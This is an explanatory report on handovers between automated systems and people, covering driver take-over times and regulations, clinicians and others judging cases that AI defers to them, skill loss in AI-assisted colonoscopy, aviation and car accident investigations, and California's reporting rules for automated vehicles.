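In the final version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint describe an inverted U. Results improve as the time budget rises above the time a driver needs, then worsen when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will take and add a buffer. A car might then give more warning to someone holding a tablet than to someone watching the road. However, the relationship is qualitative, and nobody has established how large the buffer should be. The prediction would also have to work for the drivers who are slowest to take over, who are the hardest to predict and have the most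 to lose from an error.

### How much time regulators allow

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads at Level 3. If the driver does not respond to a take-over request, the system must stop the car. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to do so, except in a severe failure, when it may start at once. According to an introduction to the regulation by MarkLines, an automotive information service, an active system must manage all situations, including failures, without endangering the occupants or other road users.

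Ten seconds is more than three times the average take-over time in simulators, and longer than the seven-second budget that many experimenters use. About 1 in 230 of the distracted drivers in the invented example above would still need longer.

When a driver in a simulator experiment does not take over in time, the car usually reaches the hazard. Under Regulation 157, the car stops itself, so a driver who misses the request is much less likely to crash, although the stationary car can endanger the traffic behind. The regulation does not cover Level 2 functions, so their drivers have no guarantee that the car will stop.

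Regulation 157 also requires the car's entertainment screens to shut off as soon as the car issues a request. This should help drivers notice the request, but it doesn't affect their phones. According to Zhang and colleagues' results, holding an object delays the driver far more than looking at a fixed screen.

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including cars with no driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements. A companion text, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it was already approved under the new rules.

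The new regulation requires a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. If a car still relies on a person, the manufacturer would presumably have to show that people can take over in the time they get. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* and added that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

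### What simulators leave out

Manufacturers who rely on simulator results in a safety case need to know how those results differ from real driving. One limit of the 129 studies, according to *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), is that participants know they are in an experiment. Someone who volunteers for a study of automated driving expects the automation to fail at some point. The Norwegian drivers even practised taking over several times before each run.

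Such expectations probably make people faster than they would be on the road. Most of the 129 studies also put the same drivers through several conditions, and drivers respond about a second faster on their second attempt. The first attempt is a better guide to how a commuter would respond after months without having to take over. But even then, participants have spent only a short time with the automation, so a simulator session cannot show what happens after a year of uneventful trips.

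The lack of danger in a simulator may bias the results in the opposite direction, because a driver who feels safe has less reason to hurry. People may also take risks with a simulated car that they would not take with their own. Experimenters cannot avoid this problem by staging real emergencies, because it would be unethical to have volunteers drive toward a real obstacle that they might hit.

Data from real cars suggest that take-over times differ greatly between real cars and simulators, though they don't settle which are longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, where nearly all the studies used simulators. But people who test cars for manufacturers have usually trained for the job and are watching the road, so their times are a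 poor guide to how quickly an owner who is reading email would take over.

Zhang and colleagues think that simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly even when the number of seconds is wrong. It is reasonable to conclude from simulator studies that holding a phone slows people down, but much riskier to conclude that a particular driver needs 3.5 seconds or that 1 in 28 will be too late.

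### Cases that software passes to people

People who receive a deferred case usually have more time than a driver, but the handover can still change how well they judge it. Most models of deferral assume it does not. Experimenters have tested this assumption by telling some people the software has left a case to them and comparing their answers with those of people who were not told.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. They designed a system that sorts the pictures and defers about 1 per cent of them to a person. They estimated that this would take at most about 3 hours of human work a month, compared with 302 hours if people checked every picture.

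Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 deferred pictures to each of 198 people recruited online and asked whether an animal was present. Some pictures came with no message. Others came with a note that the AI had deferred, with the AI's own guess, or with both. People were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the note made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but did not test this.

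Showing the AI's guess made people less accurate overall. On pictures the AI got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 50.6 per cent in the other conditions. A system that hands over a case because it is unsure may therefore do better not to show its guess.

In this experiment, the overall human error rate also did not carry over to deferred cases. The volunteers who first labelled the Serengeti pictures were right about 96 per cent of the time, while the experiment's participants did only slightly better than chance. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the participants were newcomers and the researchers had chosen pictures on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

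Clinicians responded less well to deferral in an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The researchers gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians chose which of three treatments to give each patient. They judged the first three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong.

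| Decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians were more accurate when the AI deferred than when it showed wrong predictions, and the deferrals prevented many unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when the AI deferred than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that, in this illness, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

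Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it. The experimenters had tried to prevent this by making each participant confirm that the AI might or might not have judged the disease to be present. Alternatively, the predictions that remained visible may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other diseases. In the Serengeti experiment, participants answered only one question about each picture, so they could not make either mistake.

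Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. That suggests training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, which may explain part of the difference. Tiredness or loss of interest might also have affected the later cases, because the cases without AI always came first. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong and would be less accurate.

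The mix of deferred cases can also affect people's judgement. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.21 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10 per cent of all the X-rays to people, they passed on 38 to 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung. This caution is sensible, since the software is weakest on conditions it rarely saw in training. In other datasets, however, when the researchers made one category very rare in training, that category made up around 90 per cent of the cases some methods handed over.

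To see how such an unbalanced set affects people, the researchers asked volunteers to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They analysed the answers of 226 people. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90 per cent smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90 per cent non-smooth ones. The researchers did not tell participants the proportions or give them feedback on their answers.

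People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when the two kinds were equally common, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten galaxies were smooth. This was surprising because earlier research on airport screening and mammograms had found that people tend to miss rare targets. The participants may have behaved like students who doubt the next "B" in a test because the last five answers were all "B". In the unbalanced groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched.

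This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and a radiologist who knows that most scans are healthy may not expect an even mix. But Pesenti and colleagues suggest an easy remedy. A system could tell people that the cases it hands over may be mostly of one kind.

### Losing skill through lack of practice

The people in these experiments took over after using the automation for only minutes, whereas Bainbridge's argument about fading skill concerns months or years of use. The clearest recent test of that argument comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

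In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

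If AI caused the drop, the doctors had become worse at working alone within a few months. This would harm patients only when the AI was unavailable or a doctor chose not to use it. A centre that used a reliable tool in every examination could still find more adenomas overall, and no one would notice the loss of skill until the tool failed.

However, the study was observational, and doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI or go without it, so it can't show that AI was responsible. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and detection rates may also have changed with the season or for some unrelated reason. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on such tools, advises caution in interpreting the result, while the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* treats it as emerging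 evidence that skills may decline.

By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six endoscopists.

In a larger test from Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rough substitute for finding an adenoma.

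| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

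The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for polyps was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The intervals overlap, so the Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, but three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after losing it, too few to show whether those three had become worse.

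## Accident investigations in aviation and driving

Accident investigations, unlike simulator experiments, deal with people who were in real danger and were not waiting for the automation to fail. Flight recorders and car computers log what the automation measured and when it disengaged, often to a fraction of a second, and cockpit recordings capture what the pilots said.

### Air France 447: a sudden loss of data

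Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The aircraft was in cloud and light turbulence. The timeline below comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

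| Time | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control. The flight computers drop their protection against stalling. | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The aircraft is climbing, and its nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
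| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again after 29 seconds. | The other pilot has asked several times for a descent. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stops. | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
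| About 2:12:17 | The nose drops a little and the stall warning starts again. | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. | Nobody has identified the stall. |

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. On this aircraft, the stall warning depended on sensors whose readings the computers rejected below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot lowered the nose.

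It made sense for the autopilot to disconnect, because an autopilot that relies on a false airspeed may make control movements that don't suit the aircraft's real speed. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the control system reacted as its designers intended when it rejected the airspeed data. The BEA found that on two other flights, crews had switched an autopilot back on when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

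The aircraft was also still flyable. The BEA simulated the seconds after the disconnection without the pilot's control stick inputs. The aircraft would gradually have rolled further to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the speed readings came back, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends. Instead, in less than a minute, the aircraft left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly safely.

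The crew identified the loss of speed readings within about eleven seconds but did not connect it with that procedure. Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in the procedure or in flying by hand. The cockpit equipment gave them little help. A monitor designed to catch problems such as iced probes had triggered and caused the flight computers to change mode, but no message on the crew's fault display identified the cause. The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which might lead a crew to fear flying too fast. The guidance bars on the pilots' screens vanished and reappeared, at times indicating that the pilots should raise the nose. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning.

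On Air France Flight 447, the automation handed control to the crew without the information that explained why. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of three sources of airspeed. It regarded their initial surprise as natural for any crew, but found it harder to explain why the pilot flying kept the nose up. The BEA also criticised an assumption in the aircraft's safety case, that a startled crew can always steady the aircraft first and then work out what is wrong. The co-pilot who was trying to diagnose the fault stopped watching the flight path, and as the flight path worsened, the fault became harder to diagnose.

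Other crews lost their airspeed readings and recovered. The BEA studied 13 such events on Airbus A330s and A340s in cruise. The autopilot disconnected by itself in all 13, and every aircraft stayed within its safe flying range. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. One set of readings stayed wrong for 3 minutes 20 seconds, while the initial fault on Flight 447 did not last much more than a minute on any display.

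These flights are the best evidence that the autopilot's caution was sound, but they give less support to the plan for what the crew should do next. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the airspeed procedure, and four of them had not recognised the problem. The crews stayed safe because they kept the nose roughly where it was or descended. In another case, in 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected. This set off several stall warnings, and the pilots pushed the nose down hard and recovered.

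### Roselawn: a gradual build-up

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184 was circling at 10,000 feet near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting for permission to continue to Chicago. The aircraft, a twin-propeller ATR 72 airliner, had 68 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) reconstructs how ice gathered on the wings while the autopilot flew.

At about 15:33 drag increased slightly, probably because of ice. The crew then extended the flaps to bring the nose down, and at 15:41 the recorder logged the wing de-icing system coming on. One pilot mentioned ice at 15:48, and the first officer said at 15:55 "we still got ice", but they didn't discuss it further. Rubber strips along the front of the wing were inflating to crack the ice off, as designed. But the aircraft was flying through unusually large drops of freezing drizzle, which left a ridge of ice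 behind the strips and in front of the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll an aircraft left or right.

A minute later the aircraft began descending to 8,000 feet. It went slightly too fast for its flap setting, a warning sounded, and the crew retracted the flaps. The autopilot then raised the nose to hold the selected rate of descent without them. At 15:57:33 this took the wing past the angle at which air could flow smoothly over the ridge. The air, which normally pushes an aileron back towards the centre, now forced the right one away from it. The autopilot disconnected because the ailerons moved faster than its limits allowed.

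Within a quarter of a second the ailerons were fully deflected, and the aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right. The pilots partly corrected the roll, but as the nose came up the airflow separated again and the aircraft rolled completely over. It hit a soybean field about 24 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

According to the NTSB's revised findings (2002), holding the wings level at the start of the upset would have taken 60 pounds of force on the control wheel. The regulations allowed that much force, but the NTSB judged that a crew who met it suddenly, with no warning or relevant training, would most likely not recover in time.

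It is less clear how much the autopilot had hidden from the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later prohibited autopilot use on aircraft with similar controls whenever pilots could see signs of severe icing. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* explains that an autopilot "may mask tactile cues" that an aircraft is handling worse. A pilot flying by hand might have noticed a change in the controls, and would at least have been holding the wheel. But at Roselawn, although the ice built up gradually, the ailerons reached almost full deflection about half a second after they first moved, perhaps too abruptly for anyone to feel the change developing. The NTSB's revised statement of probable cause does not mention the autopilot.

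Investigators also disagreed about what the crew should have known. The NTSB found that the crew had no reason to expect the ice to cause a sudden disconnection and loss of aileron control. The BEA, which took part because the aircraft was French-built, replied that the airline and its crews had received warnings that in such icing the autopilot could disconnect by itself and the aircraft could then roll. It blamed the crew for staying in known icing conditions. The NTSB faulted the manufacturer and the French regulator in its 1996 report, but in its 2002 revision it said only that the aircraft was susceptible to this loss of control and that the crew could not recover. On either account, the safest time for a person to act was well before the autopilot disconnected.

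The two accidents call for different remedies. On Flight 447, an earlier handover would not have helped, because the readings failed within seconds. The crew needed practice in holding the aircraft steady and a clear statement of the fault. At Roselawn, more than 20 minutes passed between the first sign of extra drag and the upset, so an instrument that detected the ice ridge could have prompted the pilots to leave the area. Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden drift. The FAA's directives make the handover early and deliberate. Under them, pilots must hold the control wheel firmly while they disengage the autopilot, so that any hidden force doesn't surprise them.

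### Autopilot in the last second before a crash

Tesla's Autopilot, despite its name, is a Level 2 function. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expanded an inquiry into it in June 2022, the agency had analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or roadside vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, although the hazard had been visible for about eight seconds.

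A function that detects a hazard late will also disengage late, so the figures do not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would get the blame, although many people took them as evidence of this. The sample also makes late handovers look more typical than they are. If Autopilot disengaged five seconds before a hazard and the driver steered round it, there was no crash for NHTSA to include.

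Switching off would also have been a poor way to hide a crash from the regulator, because NHTSA's reporting rules cover any crash in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Evidence of a deliberate design would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents or tests in which the software switched off when it could still have braked.

People in simulators take nearly three seconds on average to respond, so a driver with less than a second can do almost nothing. But one second of full braking from 110 km/h would cut the car's speed to about 81 km/h and remove almost half of the impact energy. A disengagement that also releases the brakes can therefore make a crash worse, even when it comes too late to change what the car hits. A car that ends its steering assistance but continues emergency braking avoids that problem.

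The earlier seven seconds matter more, because an attentive driver could have used them. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the inquiry, concentrates on why drivers did not. NHTSA examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

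| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering assistance by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to turn on and did enough of the driving to encourage confidence, but that its checks on the driver's attention were too weak. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. When NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it opened another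 to find out whether the recall had worked.

The 111 accidental disengagements are unusual handovers because the driver ends the steering assistance by moving the wheel and may not know that they are now steering. A driver who has missed the change needs an unmistakable signal that the assistance is off, and a longer time budget for taking over would not help.

Weak supervision and late disengagement also make each other worse. A late disengagement may matter little if the driver is watching the road, because the driver has already started to brake, but if the driver has stopped watching, nothing the system does in the final second is likely to help. NHTSA's findings therefore support stronger checks on attention throughout the trip more than any particular rule about when Autopilot should switch off. They don't show whether people drive more safely with Autopilot than without it, because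 the report does not compare the crashes with the distance driven.

### Full Self-Driving and late warnings

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also requires a driver to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone, so sun glare, dust and fog can obscure its view. In 2021, Tesla added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and on 18 March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

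NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that analysis, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the warning was missing or left the driver too little time. In each of these, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

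This resembles Roselawn more than Air France 447. Glare or dust may build up over many seconds while the car continues to steer smoothly, so the driver can't tell from the car's behaviour that the cameras' view is getting worse. The fault here is too little caution, since an earlier warning would have given the driver time and might have prevented the crash. It could have reduced both the harm counted against Tesla and the total harm.

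An early handover would not fully solve the problem, because low sun also dazzles people, so the driver may see little better than the cameras did. Requesting a handover every time the sun was low would add to the false alarms. Slowing down gently when visibility first drops would help whether the driver or the system ends up in control.

Tesla started work on improved detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that it had developed a way of processing camera signals that eliminated the problem of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the updated detection system or which cars had it.

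The crash count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes involving the system, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Six more recent incidents had not yet been analysed. By then the investigation had raised concerns about a defect, but NHTSA had not made a final decision.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

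On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco with a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in traffic, according to a law firm's account summarised by Koopman (2024). A human-driven car hit her first and threw her into the Cruise vehicle's path.

According to the technical analysis, as reported by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), stopped, and then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was pinned under the car and seriously injured, but survived. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side-impact collision, which triggered the attempt to pull over.

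Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical causes, identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

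Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car that stays in its lane can cause another one. Cruise's designers had made it a default response, but it was safe only if nobody was under or in front of the car. Because the software misread the collision, it pulled the car over when almost any movement was dangerous.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the lane leads to a serious injury after one collision in 200, because someone runs into the stationary car. Suppose also that moving always causes a serious injury if a person is underneath, and carries no other risk. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 200. Software that was 99 per cent sure the space was clear should still not move the car, because the remaining chance is 1 in 100.

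Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. In its recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Krisher (2023) reported that with the new software, cars would remain stopped in similar cases. This removes the danger to a person under the car, but the car blocks the road more often, which moves some of the risk to the people behind it.

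The accident also shows how an account of a crash can leave out the harm done by a safety manoeuvre. A human driver caused the first collision, so a report that ended at the impact would have made the crash look mostly like that driver's fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the robotaxi had moved forward again and dragged the woman.

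Cruise commissioned both the technical analysis and the law firm's review of its dealings with regulators. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that safety engineering and operational safety practices were outside the scope of both reports. The reports are good sources for speeds and distances, but less useful for judging whether Cruise should have foreseen that pulling over could injure someone.

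### Why accident reports can't give a failure rate

Accident investigations start when something has gone wrong, so they leave out the times a driver takes over from Autopilot and steers round a parked fire engine. NHTSA's 211 frontal collisions therefore can't show how often drivers fail when they need to take over. The failure rate would be 21 per cent if drivers had needed to take over 1,000 times, but about 0.02 per cent if they had needed to a million times. In the worked example earlier, handing over stopped being worthwhile when receivers failed more than 12 per cent of the time, so the 211 crashes are compatible with either a harmful policy or an excellent one.

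The BEA's study of 13 other flights comes closer to measuring how often handovers fail, because it includes handovers that ended well. The flights were not a random sample, since the BEA chose them because the airlines could supply recorded data and crew reports, and it left out several other known events for lack of information. Even in a random sample, 13 recoveries out of 13 would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 20 per cent. The BEA also found that crews often describe such incidents too imprecisely for anyone to analyse them, so even in aviation, which investigates its failures thoroughly, there is little record of many successful handovers.

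## What disengagement reports and crash counts leave out

California came closer than accident investigators to counting the handovers that ended safely. From 2014, the state required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often the automation had disengaged. The federal government separately collects crash reports. Both counts depend on rules about which events to attribute to the automation, and those rules are hardest to write for the seconds around a handover.

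### What California asked companies to record

Under the old rule, which the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) reproduces with its amendments, a company had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. The company also stated the type of road, who had ended autonomous mode and what had caused the problem.

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that time, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Every company with a testing permit had to file, whether or not its cars carried a safety driver. Cars running under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer a service to the public, were exempt. So when a company moved a fleet from testing into service, its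 disengagements no longer appeared in the reports. The reports also left out simulations, driving in other states and any system below Level 3, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Each company reported its mileage and number of disengagements, so anyone could divide one by the other and rank the companies. Hawkins pointed out in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that there was little else to go on. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, followed by Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and reported six disengagements. With so few events, its true figure could plausibly have been from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so the ranking could not show whose cars were better. The California DMV states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

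### How the score fails in both directions

More data would not have solved the main problem. Suppose three companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's cars meet 20 situations they can't handle safely.

| Company | Necessary take-overs | Precautionary take-overs | Collisions | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers take over only when they need to | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
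| Drivers take over at the slightest doubt | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The software carries on, and drivers rarely step in | 5 | 0 | 3 | 20,000 |

The second company has the worst score even though its drivers are the most careful. The third has the best score because its cars kept going in 15 situations where someone should have taken over. Three of those situations ended in crashes, which anyone who also read the companies' collision reports would notice. Over a shorter distance, though, the third company might have had no crashes, and its cars would have looked excellent.

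A disengagement score counts every handover as a failure of the system, even one that prevented a crash, so a company can improve its score by avoiding handovers. The incentive reverses when crashes are counted only while the system is engaged, because a company can then lower its count by handing over just before a crash. Neither incentive depends on how well the driver copes with taking over.

### What researchers learned from the reports

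Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed individual entries in the first reports and found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control after a disengagement. Reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, which they interpreted as growing trust. If that is right, even trained drivers become slower as a system improves, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. These averages, like the other take-over times that manufacturers have reported, are a poor guide to how quickly ordinary drivers would take over.

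Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, studied 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over about 1.1 million miles, or roughly one disengagement every 210 miles. They traced 64 per cent of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems used for perception and driving decisions. They calculated that the cars had between 15 and 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. The range is wide partly because some companies had driven very little. The comparison also makes the cars look worse because test companies had to report minor bumps that ordinary motorists often don't report.

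In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) described the disengagement data as fragmented and criticised the reporting regulations. The reports were therefore more useful for studying why automation disengages than for judging how safe it is.

### What California collects now

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that abolished disengagement reporting. It "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, because it included precautionary and routine take-overs. Companies had told the department that, of the measures under discussion, disengagements had the weakest connection with safety.

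The companies had a good argument, but they also had an interest in the outcome. An earlier draft would have expanded the reports and made them monthly. It would also have required a report whenever a driverless test car blocked an active emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks, which would have captured harm to bystanders directly. The California DMV records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports.

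Three measures replaced the old count:

| Measure | What a company must report | Who files |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a safety driver; Level 3 cars in service |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests; Level 4 and 5 cars in service |
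| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (11 km/h), on a road with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more | Tests only |

The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets the first monthly reports for 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports, which cover cars in service, for 30 September. Companies must also report crashes and mileage for both test cars and cars in service. This partly closes the old gap because anyone can now compare a deployed fleet's immobilisations with the distance it drives.

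An immobilisation report must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on railway tracks. These details concern the people a cautious stop can put at risk. The old reports mostly described what had gone wrong inside the test car.

### What the new measures still miss

Companies still have to judge why a driver took over, as they did under the old rule. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading for a cyclist it has not detected, the company could call this a malfunction or a precaution. The definition is broad, covering situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", but a company that reads it narrowly will report fewer failures.

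The California DMV's definition of an immobilisation also excludes some obstructions. A driverless car that cannot determine how to pass a roadworks crew may stop in its lane and wait for remote assistance, meaning advice from a person elsewhere. If the advice gets it moving, nobody has retrieved or driven the car, so as the definition is worded, the stop does not count, however long it lasted. A five-minute stop delays an ambulance behind the car equally whether it ends with remote advice or a tow truck. Several such incidents in San Francisco and elsewhere contributed to the new rules.

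Hard-braking reports leave out fleets in service and roads with limits below 35 mph, which include many city streets. The California DMV limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and because it did not want reports of "benign safety maneuvers". That concern is reasonable, since a car should brake hard for a child. A company must state what kind of object triggered the braking, or that the car had recognised none, which helps separate good stops from needless ones, but it does not have to say what happened to the car behind.

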